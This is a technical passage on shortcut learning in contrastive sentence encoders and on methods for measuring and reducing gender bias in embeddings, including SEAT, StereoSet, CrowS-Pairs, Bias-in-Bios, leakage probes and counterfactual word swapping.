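Tan, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *A Sentence is Worth 128 Pseudo Tokens*, tested SimCSE on sentence pairs where length is misleading. From five of the seven similarity datasets, they kept similar pairs whose lengths differed by more than five words and dissimilar pairs whose lengths differed by less than two. SimCSE averaged 76.9 on the full datasets and 71.1 on these pairs. They also noticed that SimCSE cuts off training sentences after 32 tokens, which gives all the long ones the same length. Raising the limit to 64 or 128 tokens lowered the average on the seven datasets from 76.25 to 75.20 and 75.29 respectively.

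Tan and colleagues' own method adds an attention layer, which computes weighted averages, to the BERT encoder during training. The layer converts every sentence into 128 pseudo tokens, which are learned vectors that stand for no particular word, and then maps the result back. Every sentence thus has the same length at one stage. After training, Tan and colleagues discard the extra layer and use the encoder alone. It scored 74.4 on the misleading pairs, 4.1 points below its score on the full datasets, while SimCSE dropped 5.9 points. Equal length does not fully explain the improvement, because sequences of 64 or 256 pseudo tokens also equalise length but scored 75.88 and 75.55 on the seven datasets, slightly below SimCSE.

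Chanchani and Huang (2023) propose a simpler repair in *Composition-contrastive Learning for Sentence Embeddings*. They split each sentence in half, encode the halves separately and use the average of the two embeddings as the positive. Neither half is as long as the original, so length is a poor guide to which positive belongs to which sentence. Their average score on the seven datasets was 78.18. They also plotted the embeddings of the STS-B development sentences in two dimensions, coloured by word count. Short sentences formed several clusters with SimCSE and were more scattered with the new method. The plot is consistent with a length shortcut, although short sentences might also cluster because they have similar content.

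Dropout copies share their words as well as their length. In *DebCSE*, Miao, Du and Zhang (2023) measured word overlap as the number of shared words divided by the length of the longer sentence. For dropout training, the overlap was 1.0 in positive pairs and 0.09 in negative pairs, so an encoder could identify nearly every positive by counting shared words. In human-written inference data, the overlap was 0.38 in entailment pairs and 0.28 in contradictions, which makes counting much less useful.

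To imitate the human-written data, Miao and colleagues generate several candidate positives by translating a sentence into Chinese and back or by summarising it, and favour those with different wording but similar meaning. For negatives, they favour sentences with similar wording but a different meaning. This brought the overlap to 0.56 for positives and 0.21 for negatives, and the average score to 80.33. But a good paraphrase of "She is a nurse" still refers to a woman, so this method does not remove gender from what the pair shares.

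### What random masking and deletion change

Random masking replaces some words in one copy of the text with blank tokens, and random deletion removes them. Both make the encoder rely less on any single word, because that word is sometimes missing from the positive example. Unlike masking, deletion also shortens the text.

Neither dropout nor random masking targets the unwanted words. If masking hides 15% of words at random, "she" survives in 85% of the copies of "She is a nurse". Longer texts usually repeat the signal. If a biography contains five gendered words, masking hides all five in fewer than one copy in 10,000. Masking might even strengthen the representation of gender, because the encoder can use a surviving "her" to match a copy that has lost its "she". Random masking is also as likely to hide "wonderful" as "Spielberg", so it doesn't train the encoder to rely more on "wonderful",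 the word that determines the label.

Random edits do little for similarity scores. Gao and colleagues found that deleting words made SimCSE worse, and Tan and colleagues repeated the test with momentum contrast. Their average on the seven datasets was 75.46 without edits, 75.40 with random deletion and 73.78 with reordered words. Wu and colleagues lengthened the positive by inserting blank tokens, which scored 83.08 on the STS-B development set, slightly above SimCSE. These scores do not measure how much gender information the embeddings contain, but the arithmetic suggests that random edits would remove little of it. Swapping every gendered word has a different effect, because the positive then never has the same gendered words as the original.

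### Feature suppression

An encoder can also leave out features that a task needs. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in images and calls it feature suppression. The paper defines a feature as suppressed if the embeddings have the same distribution for every value of the feature, and as distinguished if different values always map to separate regions of the embedding space.

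They prove two propositions about the InfoNCE loss with infinitely many negatives. The first is that an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it suppresses a given feature or distinguishes it. The proof assumes that each image has several independent features, such as colour and shape, and that the values of each feature are spread evenly over a sphere. An encoder that represents only colour then gives both copies of an image the same embedding, which is perfect alignment, and spreads different images evenly, which is perfect uniformity. An encoder that represents only shape does equally well, so the loss does not favour either one, and more training would not change that.

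Gender does not fit the assumption because it has too few values to spread sentences over a sphere by itself. The proof also relies on two images almost never having exactly the same colour, so that colour alone can tell them apart. The two nurse sentences differ only in gender, so an encoder must use gender to separate them.

Robinson and colleagues tested the idea on two image collections. Each Trifeature image has one of ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures, and each STL-digits image is a photograph of an object covered with copies of a handwritten digit. They trained 33 encoders on Trifeature and 7 on STL-digits with different settings, then trained simple classifiers to recover each feature from the frozen embeddings. Encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss represented colour and digits better, but shape, texture and the photographed objects worse. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) describes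 a similar result for two widely used image methods, which both represented the digit much better than the object in pictures that combine the two.

At a high temperature or with easy negatives, the Trifeature encoders represented colour well but shape and texture badly. Lowering the temperature or making the negatives harder improved shape and texture but made colour worse.

The second proposition explains this trade-off. If an image, its positive and its negatives all have the same value of a feature, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses that feature. For example, if every image in a batch is a triangle, shape cannot help identify the positive. To minimise the loss, the encoder has to spread the triangles over the whole sphere by colour and texture, and do the same for a batch of circles. Triangles and circles are then distributed over the sphere in the same way, so an embedding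 carries no information about shape.

### Choosing what the pairs have in common

The basic rule for choosing pairs is that training weakens features that differ between a text and its positive, and strengthens those that differ only between the text and its negatives. The second proposition extends this rule to features that differ in neither.

| Positive | Negatives | Effect on the feature | Example for "She is a nurse" |
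|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | Training can strengthen it | A dropout copy as the positive, with "He is a nurse" in the batch |
| Same | Same | It does not help, and an ideal encoder suppresses it | A dropout copy as the positive, in a batch of sentences about women |
| Different | Same or different | Training weakens it | "He is a nurse" as the positive |

To remove gender, a developer can swap the gender in the positive or fill each batch with sentences of one gender. Only the swap directly pulls "She is a nurse" and "He is a nurse" together. Batches of one gender would still allow an encoder that rotates the embeddings of all sentences about women by a quarter turn. If the embeddings covered the sphere evenly before and after the rotation, no classifier could recover gender from them, so there would be no leakage. The two sentences could still be far apart, though, so the embedding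 would not be invariant to gender. A real network may never learn such a rotation, but leakage and invariance still need separate tests.

The rule also implies that relying too heavily on edited negatives is risky. If every negative for a film review were the same review with the verdict reversed, all of them would have the same subject, so the encoder could discard the subject and keep only the opinion. Random sentences in the batch prevent this because they also differ from the review in subject.

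An experiment on audio gives the clearest answer to how much a feature has to help before an encoder learns it. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (Tonmoy, 2026) studies a model that embeds audio clips and their captions in one space. Training on a large amount of additional speech raised the model's accuracy at recognising spoken keywords from 13.3% to 89.4%, but lowered its accuracy at recognising a speaker's emotion from 34.8% to 21.1%. Further training on 7,442 clips, in which 91 actors speak the same twelve sentences in six emotions, raised emotion accuracy to 50.8% and lowered keyword accuracy by about five points.

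Training on four times as many clips with captions that named an emotion or a sound such as laughter, for the same number of passes, left emotion accuracy at 21.0%. The captions also mentioned ducks, trains or rain, so the model could match clips to captions without using the voice. When Tonmoy used the same clips but reduced the variety of captions until they differed only in emotion, emotion accuracy rose by an average of 8.9 points over three runs. Putting clips of similar scenes in the same batch did not help.

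If text encoders behave in the same way, they can usually separate random Wikipedia sentences by subject matter, and training on those sentences may even weaken the encoding of gender, as the extra speech weakened the encoding of emotion. Training on negatives that differ from the original only in gender should strengthen it. Whether a dataset includes such negatives would then be a better guide to how strongly the embedding encodes gender than whether the dataset mentions gender.

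### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification to make encoders use more features at once. It alters the embeddings during training instead of the images. For each original, it moves the positive's embedding a small distance $\varepsilon$ directly away from the original and each negative's embedding the same distance towards it. These are the movements of that size that raise the loss most. They lower the positive's similarity by $\varepsilon$ and raise each negative's by $\varepsilon$, so the loss becomes

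$$-\log\frac{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{(s_i^-+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

where $s^+$ is the positive's similarity to the original and $s_i^-$ that of negative $i$. Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one. The change takes two lines of code and adds no noticeable computation.

Features that easily separate the pairs no longer bring the loss close to zero, so learning other features can lower it further. On Trifeature, the method improved the encoding of colour, shape and texture simultaneously at all three temperatures that Robinson and colleagues tried. On a set of photographs in 100 categories, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1% at the best value of $\varepsilon$. On lung scans, the embeddings explained 62% of the variation in a measure of lung function, up from 57%.

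*Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) tests the method on encoders trained on images and their captions, which mainly use the few easily detected features that an image and its caption share. It also tests an added loss term that requires each caption's embedding to predict another model's embedding of the same caption, so that the encoder cannot discard too much information.

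These remedies are a poor fit for debiasing because they encourage an encoder to keep more features, wanted or not. In the nurse example, when the similarity between the two sentences has already fallen to 0.6 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the modified loss is about 0.027, compared with 0.0005 for the ordinary loss. Gender is the only feature that can lower the modified loss further, so training would push the two sentences further apart. Suppressing a chosen feature requires training pairs that make it useless or misleading.

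### Gendered terms in supervised SimCSE

*MABEL* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2022) plots where three encoders place gendered and neutral terms. It averages each term's embeddings over several sentence templates and projects the averages onto a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep close neighbours close. The plot includes six male terms, such as "man", "he" and "father", seven female terms, such as "woman", "she" and "mother", and several neutral ones, such as "science" and "art". In plain BERT, some technical terms lay closer to "man" and some terms from the arts lay closer to "woman". Supervised SimCSE moved the gendered terms away from the neutral ones, but it also put the male and female terms in two separate clusters.

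The contradictions that supervised SimCSE uses as hard negatives could explain the clusters. A crowdworker can contradict "A man is riding a boat" by writing that a woman is riding it, which makes the gender swap a negative. If many contradictions swap gender this way, training pushes sentences about men and women apart, much as in the nurse example.

But a plot of thirteen gendered words is weak evidence. Distances between clusters in a t-SNE plot are unreliable, and the layout can change with the settings. "Man" and "woman" also mean different things, so an accurate encoder should separate them to some extent. Their separation does not show that the encoder places "nurse" closer to one than to the other, which is the bias that would harm a job applicant.

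He and colleagues' other results do not show supervised SimCSE to be more biased than BERT. They tested the models on sentence pairs such as "The woman ate a bagel" and "The nurse ate a bagel", where neither sentence implies or contradicts the other. After further training on inference data, supervised SimCSE correctly classified 95.1% of the pairs and BERT 87.9%. SimCSE may have done better because it had already trained on inference data, a concern that He and colleagues raise about their own method, MABEL. MABEL did worse on bias tests when they trained it with dropout copies instead of entailment pairs. A classifier that tries to recover gender from the embeddings of many ordinary texts would be a more direct test than the plot or the bagel sentences.

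## Measuring social bias in a text encoder

Researchers test an encoder for social bias in two main ways. Intrinsic measures examine the embeddings or the language model itself, for example by checking whether "nurse" lies closer to "woman" than to "man". Extrinsic measures train the encoder for a task, such as predicting occupations, and compare its errors for men and women. Many debiasing papers rely on intrinsic measures because they are quick and need little compute, although extrinsic measures better reflect the harm people might suffer.

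### SEAT

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). It extends a word-embedding test modeled on a psychological test of people's unconscious associations. SEAT uses two sets of target words, such as men's and women's names, and two sets of attribute words, such as career words and family words. Researchers put each word into templates that add little meaning, giving sentences such as "This is Katie" or "Adam is there", and then encode the sentences.

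The association of a target sentence $w$ is its average similarity to one attribute set minus its average similarity to the other:

$$s(w,A,B)=\mathrm{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\mathrm{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size $d$ compares the associations of the two target sets, $X$ and $Y$:

$$d=\frac{\mathrm{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x,A,B)-\mathrm{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\mathrm{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

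If $X$ holds men's names, $Y$ women's names, $A$ career words and $B$ family words, a positive $d$ means that the men's names lie relatively closer to the career words, and 0 means no difference. A permutation test assesses significance by shuffling the names between $X$ and $Y$ many times and counting how often the shuffled difference exceeds the real one.

Suppose two men's names have associations of 0.05 and 0.03, and two women's names have associations of 0.01 and −0.01. The group averages are 0.04 and 0, the standard deviation of all four values is about 0.022, and $d$ is about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2 for groups of equal size. The effect is large, even though all four associations are tiny, because the names within each group differ so little. A debiasing method that shrank every association by the same factor would leave $d$ unchanged, so judged by $d$ alone it would appear to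 have had no effect on bias.

May and colleagues applied SEAT to seven encoders. On the test of names and careers, averaged word vectors had an effect size of 1.74 and BERT only 0.08, but they warn that this doesn't show BERT is nearly free of bias, because SEAT can detect bias but cannot establish its absence. BERT's results also differed between two very similar tests, with a p-value of 0.00001 when gender was tested against maths and the arts, and 0.14 when it was tested against science and the arts. They suggest that the templates may not be as neutral as they seem, or that cosine similarity may suit these encoders badly.

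SEAT scores are also unstable. He et al. left SEAT out of their main comparison, partly because Aribandi, Tay and Metzler found in 2021 that its scores vary widely between identical runs. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change them. In tests by Cheng et al., the absolute effect size linking men's and women's names to maths or the arts was 0.254 for pretrained BERT, 1.153 after fine-tuning to classify the sentiment of reviews, and 0.150 after fine-tuning to judge grammar.

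### StereoSet

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) tests which words a language model rates as most likely. American crowdworkers wrote sentences with a gap and three ways to fill it. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft" (a stereotype), "determined" (an anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). In a second type of item, the options are whole sentences that might follow the first. Five other workers classified the options, and the researchers kept an item if at least three agreed. The final dataset has 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion.

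As a gap-filling model, BERT can assign a probability to each option. Nadeem and colleagues calculate three scores from these probabilities:

- The language modelling score (LM) is the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one. The ideal is 100.
- The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of items in which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype. The ideal is 50.
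- The idealized context association test score (ICAT) combines the two, and the ideal is 100.

$$\mathrm{ICAT}=\mathrm{LM}\times\frac{\min(\mathrm{SS},\,100-\mathrm{SS})}{50}$$

He and colleagues report an LM of 84.17 and an SS of 60.28 for BERT on the gender items. ICAT is LM times the smaller of SS and 100 − SS, divided by 50, which gives 84.17 × 39.72 / 50 = 66.86.

A model that guesses has an LM of 50 and an SS of 50, so it looks perfectly unbiased on SS alone, but its ICAT is 50 × 50/50 = 50. This is a practical problem, since He and colleagues' version of FairFil has an SS of 50.93 but an LM of only 44.85. ICAT penalises such a model, but a low ICAT doesn't show whether the model is biased or poor at modelling language. A fluent model with an LM of 100 that chooses the stereotype three times out of four also has an ICAT of 50.

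Researchers still use ICAT, sometimes in a changed form. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), which studies models stored at lower numerical precision, rescales ICAT to run from 0 to 1, with lower values better. It also counts how often the model picks each of the three options. A model that guesses at random then picks a meaningful option two times out of three and gets a bias score of 0.33, equivalent to an ICAT of 67 instead of the 50 it would get under the original method. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

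Another weakness of StereoSet is that its options differ in how common they are. One item offers "overbearing" and "accomplished" to complete a sentence about someone's mother, and a model may prefer one word simply because it appeared more often in the training data.

### CrowS-Pairs

Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) designed *CrowS-Pairs* to avoid the frequency problem. Crowdworkers wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they refer to. One pair describes a discovery as unexpected from "a female astrophysicist" or "a male astrophysicist". The dataset has 1,508 pairs covering nine kinds of bias, including race, gender, religion, age and disability.

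Take the sentences "John ran into his old football friend" and "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend". "John" is probably the more common name in the training data, so comparing the probabilities of the names would favour the first sentence. Nangia and colleagues instead keep the words that differ, mask each shared word in turn, and add up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the masked words:

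$$\mathrm{score}(S)=\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid U_{\setminus u_i}, M)$$

Here $M$ is the set of words that differ, $U$ is the set of shared words, and $U_{\setminus u_i}$ is $U$ without $u_i$. The result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence scores higher, so an unbiased model should get 50. BERT scored 60.5, RoBERTa 64.1 and ALBERT, another relative of BERT, 67.0.

Nangia and colleagues had crowdworkers check samples from both datasets, and 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples passed, compared with 62% from StereoSet. But one of their own published pairs contrasts people from the Middle East with people from "the Canada", so a model might prefer the stereotype because the other sentence is ungrammatical. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that CrowS-Pairs focuses on American stereotypes and that its short, isolated sentences cannot capture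 bias that develops over a longer text.

Only 262 of the pairs concern gender, so each one changes the score by about 0.4 points. A model that chose at random would score between 44 and 56 about 95% of the time. A difference of two or three points between debiasing methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, in their original form, test a model's word predictions, not its sentence embeddings. Encoders built for search usually have no layer that predicts words. Debiasing can also leave the word-prediction layer mismatched with the encoder, which makes its predictions partly random and pushes both stereotype scores towards 50.

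### Bias-in-Bios

The dataset of online biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected tests whether a classifier recognises people's occupations equally well for men and women. The true-positive rate for a gender $g$ and an occupation $y$ is the share of people of that gender in that occupation whom the classifier labels correctly. The gap is the difference between the two genders:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y}=P(\hat Y=y \mid G=g,\,Y=y) \qquad \mathrm{Gap}_{g,y}=\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y}-\mathrm{TPR}_{\sim g,y}$$

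$Y$ is the true occupation, $\hat Y$ the predicted one, $G$ the person's gender and $\sim g$ the other gender. In the earlier example of 100 surgeons, the classifier found 10 of the 20 women and 60 of the 80 men, so the rates are 0.50 and 0.75, and the gap for women is −0.25.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the gap for women correlated with women's share of the occupation, with a correlation between 0.82 and 0.86 for their three classifiers. After they deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", the correlation was still between 0.71 and 0.74.

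Later papers often summarise the 28 gaps in a single number. He and colleagues report the overall difference between men and women and the root mean square of the gaps, which is the square root of the average squared gap. For BERT, the overall difference was only 1.2 percentage points, but the root mean square was 14.4 points. The overall difference can be close to zero even when individual surgeons and nurses are treated very unequally, because an advantage for women in some occupations offsets a disadvantage in others.

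The gap does not measure the encoder's contribution alone, because He et al. fine-tuned the whole encoder along with the classifier, and fine-tuning on biographies can teach a debiased encoder to link gender with occupation again. The dataset's gender labels are also inferred from pronouns and cover only two genders.

### Bias-NLI and WinoBias

He and colleagues compared BERT with supervised SimCSE on the bagel sentences, which come from Bias-NLI. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019) introduced this test, which pairs a sentence naming an occupation with one containing a gendered word, so the correct label is always neutral. The test combines 164 occupations with 27 verbs, 184 objects and three pairs of gendered words, such as "man" and "woman", to make over two million sentence pairs.

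Researchers usually report the average probability that the model gives to the neutral label, the share of pairs it labels neutral, and the share in which the neutral label's probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.7. All three should be 1. He et al. measured 0.799, 0.879 and 0.798 for BERT after training it on natural language inference data.

A model that predicted "neutral" for everything would also score 1, so the test is only useful alongside a check that the model can still do inference. Wrong answers also don't always come from gender bias, and the three scores do not separate errors caused by bias from other inference errors. For example, a model that predicts that "The nurse ate a bagel" implies both "The man ate a bagel" and "The woman ate a bagel" is bad at inference but has not linked nursing to women.

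WinoBias tests how a system links pronouns to people, a task called coreference resolution. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, wrote sentences that mention people by occupation and refer to one of them with a pronoun. In "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients", "she" is the physician, but a system that associates doctors with men may choose the secretary. The systems they tested scored an average of 21.1 F1 points higher when the correct answer matched the stereotype. F1 combines the share of correct links a system finds with the share of its links that are correct.

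Some sentences, like the one about the physician, require knowledge of the world, while in others grammar alone determines the answer. In "The manager called the cleaner and paid her", for example, "her" cannot be the manager, because the sentence would then need "herself". He and colleagues trained BERT on a standard coreference dataset and tested it on both kinds. On the first kind, it scored 86.6 when the answer matched the stereotype and 54.0 when it did not. On the second, it scored 94.7 and 82.2. (He and colleagues swap the descriptions of the two kinds, but Nangia and colleagues' description fits the scores better.) Like StereoSet, WinoBias depends on how the model represents individual words, so it does not directly test the single vector that a search system stores.

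### Low scores on embeddings and unequal errors later

Improving an intrinsic score does not reliably reduce unequal errors in a later task. He and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Goldfarb-Tarrant and others that found no dependable correlation between intrinsic scores and these errors. Results for Sent-Debias, a 2020 method that subtracts estimated gender directions from the embeddings, fit this finding. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, it reduced BERT's average absolute SEAT effect size from 0.354 to 0.256, but in He and colleagues' experiments, the root mean square gap on Bias-in-Bios was 0.144 both with and without it. FairFil lowered the SEAT average further, to 0.150, but the gap was still 0.142.

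SEAT tests an encoder with fixed weights on bland sentences of a few words. Bias-in-Bios uses biographies with a median length of 72 tokens, and in He and colleagues' version the encoder's weights change during training. A method that reduces bias in sentences like "This is Katie" may do little for a biography that mentions a women's college, especially if gender helps predict the labels the encoder is then trained on.

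### Leakage probes

A leakage probe is a classifier trained to predict a social attribute from embeddings and then tested on new texts. If the test set has equal numbers of men and women, guessing is 50% accurate, so accuracy well above that means the embeddings contain information about gender. Accuracy near 50% is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a better classifier might have found it. The probe also does not show whether a later model will use the information.

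Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained probes on nine embedding models with 19,200 synthetic CVs and tested them on another 4,800. Each CV had two versions of its biography, the original and one without names, pronouns and titles. Accuracy ranged from 96.9% to 99.5% with the original biographies and from 74.5% to 80.2% with the edited ones. The table shows six of the nine models.

| Embedding model | Original biographies | Gender words removed |
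|---|---|---|
| fastText (averaged word vectors) | 98.5% | 74.5% |
| BERT | 99.0% | 77.4% |
| RoBERTa | 96.9% | 76.8% |
| mpnet-base | 99.3% | 77.0% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 97.7% | 75.4% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 99.5% | 80.2% |

Even with fastText, which ignores word order and context, the probe identified gender in about three out of four cleaned biographies. Much of the gender signal left after cleaning must therefore come from which words a biography contains.

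The two MPNet models allow a rough test of contrastive training. all-mpnet-base-v2 is MPNet, a relative of BERT, trained further with a contrastive objective on large collections of sentence pairs. The probe was 1.6 points less accurate on the contrastively trained model in both conditions. On the original biographies, it misclassified about 110 of the 4,800 people instead of 34, which is still nearly perfect. On the cleaned biographies, the difference could largely be chance. Training for general similarity of meaning evidently left most of the gender information in place, as one would expect if ordinary sentence pairs give an encoder little reason to drop it.

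These figures are slightly weaker evidence about the embeddings than they appear to be, because the probes also received the other CV data. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys do not report how well those data alone predict gender.

The researchers also tested how gender information affects hiring scores. They trained models on suitability scores deliberately biased against women, then checked how many of the 100 best applicants, according to the unbiased scores, appeared in each model's top 100. Using the original biographies and OpenAI's larger model, 96% of the best men made the list but only 47% of the best women. Without the gender words, the figures were 86% and 71%.

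However, an encoder's leakage did not predict how equally it would treat applicants. With gender words removed, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had one of the lowest probe accuracies (74.9%) but the largest difference between men and women (20.9 points). OpenAI's smaller model had a higher accuracy (76.6%) and the smallest difference (8.9 points). Some of this variation is probably noise, because only about 50 of the 100 best applicants were women, so each woman changes the result by about two points.

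### How encoded gender carries bias into decisions

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, explain more precisely why leakage matters when the training labels are biased. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. To simulate prejudice, they raised men's scores by an average of $b$ points and lowered women's by the same average amount. They trained a model to predict these altered scores from OpenAI embeddings of the applicants' CVs, essays, transcripts and recommendation letters.

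To measure bias, they made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and other gendered words, and compared the model's predictions. Under their assumptions, the average difference is

$$\text{bias}=\text{bias}_0+2b\,(\pi_m-\pi_f)$$

where $\text{bias}_0$ is the difference that a model trained on the unaltered scores would show. The term $\pi_m$ is the average probability, judging from the embedding, that the male version belongs to a man, and $\pi_f$ is the same probability for the female version. If the embedding contained no information about gender, the two probabilities would be equal and none of the added prejudice would appear in the comparison. If it identified gender perfectly, the model would pass on the full $2b$ points.

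Isley and colleagues estimated $\pi_m-\pi_f$ at 0.91. With $b=1$, the model's predictions therefore reproduce about 1.8 points of the 2-point gap between men's and women's labels. With an advantage of 2.5 points, the largest they tried, a policy of admitting the top 20% by predicted score admitted almost no women.

They also ran a leakage probe and reported its AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman. Chance is 50%. The AUC was 99.6% for the original applications and 81.3% after a language model had removed names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender. This removal makes the male and female versions of an application identical, so the embedding is perfectly invariant to the swap, yet the probe can still often identify the applicant's gender. A model trained on the cleaned applications can therefore still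 reproduce prejudice through the remaining clues.

Isley and colleagues propose replacing the embeddings with 396 criteria, chosen with the admissions staff, on which a language model scores each application. The AUC fell to 61.7%, and the model showed virtually no bias when male and female versions were compared. The remaining leakage may reflect real differences in applicants' experience. The study covers only one programme and uses the admissions officers' original scores as ground truth, so it cannot measure how much prejudice real labels contain.

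### Gender in search encoders

In search, a test for bias can compare how well different versions of the same document match a query. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) tested five BERT-family encoders on 118 queries that do not mention gender, such as one about career opportunities for nurses. Each document had a male, a female and a neutral version. Many documents scored about the same in all three, but male versions tended to score higher than female ones, and both tended to score lower than neutral ones.

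To find where the score differences came from, Chen and colleagues ran an encoder on two versions of a document, copied an internal value from one run into the other, and measured how much the score changed. The differences started in the input vectors of the gendered words and then passed through a few attention heads in the last layers. Attention heads are the components that transfer information between words.

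The same heads also detect words that the document shares with the query. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", the neutral document can score higher because it contains "partner" and the gendered versions do not. Part of the apparent preference for neutral documents is therefore ordinary word matching. Because these heads respond to both gender and shared words, it is also harder to remove gender from these encoders without affecting relevance. Chen and colleagues could shift an encoder's preference towards male or female documents by adjusting the heads, but they did not measure whether this made the search results worse.

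### Two errors in a bias audit

Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, audited six multilingual encoders of a kind used in recruitment software. For each of the 28 occupations in Bias-in-Bios, Yadav calculated the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies. Yadav treated a lower average as more bias, reasoning that the encoder was separating men from women in the same job.

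An early version of the analysis pooled up to 290 million man-woman pairs to test whether two encoders differed. The p-value was close to zero, although the difference in similarity was only 0.0046. The test treated every pair as an independent observation, but each biography appears in thousands of pairs. For example, a thousand men and a thousand women make a million pairs from only 2,000 biographies. Bias-NLI has the same problem, because its two million sentences contain only 984 combinations of an occupation and a gendered word.

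Yadav corrected this by giving each encoder one score per occupation and comparing the 28 scores with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether increases and decreases balance. To estimate uncertainty within an occupation, Yadav resampled people instead of pairs. In this analysis, a version of the encoder E5 fine-tuned to separate relevant from irrelevant documents did not differ significantly from the original (difference −0.012, p = 0.22). Another version, distilled to copy a teacher model's outputs, had a similarity 0.177 lower than the original. Its p-value was 0.0000000075, the smallest the test can produce with 28 occupations.

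The second problem is that cosine similarities from different embedding spaces are not comparable, even with correct statistics. The typical similarity between any two texts differs between encoders for reasons unrelated to gender. The encoder LaBSE had an average similarity of 0.383 and E5 had 0.776, but this difference does not by itself show that LaBSE is more biased, so Yadav declined to rank the two.

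Fine-tuning can change the geometry of a single encoder as well. When Yadav subtracted the average embedding from every embedding, which removes the component that all texts share, the difference between the distilled version and the original became unstable and sometimes changed sign. The tiny p-value shows that similarity fell in all 28 occupations, but it would also have fallen if all the texts had moved apart, whoever they described. Contrastive training is designed to spread embeddings out, so by this measure SimCSE could seem to increase gender bias even if it treated men and women alike. A better measure would compare the similarity between men and women with the similarity between two men or two women in the same occupation.

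Yadav still concludes that distillation increases bias, because a version of StereoSet based on cosine similarity also suggests an increase. This evidence is weak, because the distilled model's preference for stereotypes about professions rose from 0.0018 to 0.0129, but its preference for stereotypes about race fell from 0.0094 to −0.0004. The analysis included 24 such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and it did not measure whether a recruiter's search results would change.

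## Writing counterfactual sentences

Paired versions of a text can be used to train an encoder as well as test it, but a badly written pair teaches it something false. The pairs may be gender swaps, which are usually positives in contrastive training, or small edits that reverse a text's label, which are usually negatives.

### Swapping gendered words

Most gender counterfactuals come from a list of word pairs. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, proposed the procedure under the name counterfactual data augmentation. It has four steps:

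1. Write a list of words that have a partner of the other gender, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress". Lu and colleagues used 124 pairs.
2. Search each training text for words on the list.
3. Copy the text and replace every listed word with its partner.
4. Add the copy to the training data with the same label as the original.

If $D$ is a dataset of texts $x$ with labels $y$, and $c$ is the swap, the new dataset is

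$$D' = D \cup \{(c(x),\,y) : (x,y)\in D\}$$

Counterfactual augmentation pairs a sentence such as "The doctor ran because he is late" with a copy that uses "she", and the pronoun refers to the doctor in both. Lu and colleagues require the two versions to differ only, or almost only, in gender. They trained a coreference system on the enlarged data and compared how strongly it linked "he" and "she" to each occupation. The average difference fell from 3.00 to 1.03, while F1 on ordinary text hardly changed (67.2 before and 67.4 after). However, they built the test sentences with the same word swap, so the test could only detect bias carried by the words on the swap list.

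Simple swaps can go wrong in several ways:

| Original | After the swap | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Her teacher was proud of her | His teacher was proud of his | "Her" corresponds to both "his" and "him" |
| her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy | his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy | "Bachelor" and "master" have other meanings |
| Laura … teaching herself some Python | Anthony … teaching herself some Python | The list lacks "herself" |
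| Queen Elizabeth | King Elizabeth | The name still indicates a woman |
| The pregnant nurse said she was tired | The pregnant nurse said he was tired | The result is grammatical but unlikely |

The accountancy and Python examples come from *FairFlow* (2024), which replaces the word list with a trained rewriting model. Lu and colleagues handle "her" with part-of-speech tags, which show whether it is a possessive. According to *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (2019), plain swapping produces ungrammatical sentences in languages with grammatical gender, including Spanish and Hebrew. In Spanish, for example, changing "el enfermero cansado" (the tired male nurse) to refer to a woman means changing all three words, to "la enfermera cansada".

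Obvious errors may be fairly rare in English. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports that 22 of 500 swapped sentences checked (4.4%) were wrong. Most of these paired a man's name with "she", as in a sports report about the baseball pitcher Onelki Garcia.

The sentence about the pregnant nurse has a different kind of problem, which a grammar checker would miss. If the sentence is used as a positive, training pulls together two sentences that both contain "pregnant". This doesn't teach the encoder to ignore that word, which suggests a woman whichever pronoun is used.

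### Names and other clues outside the list

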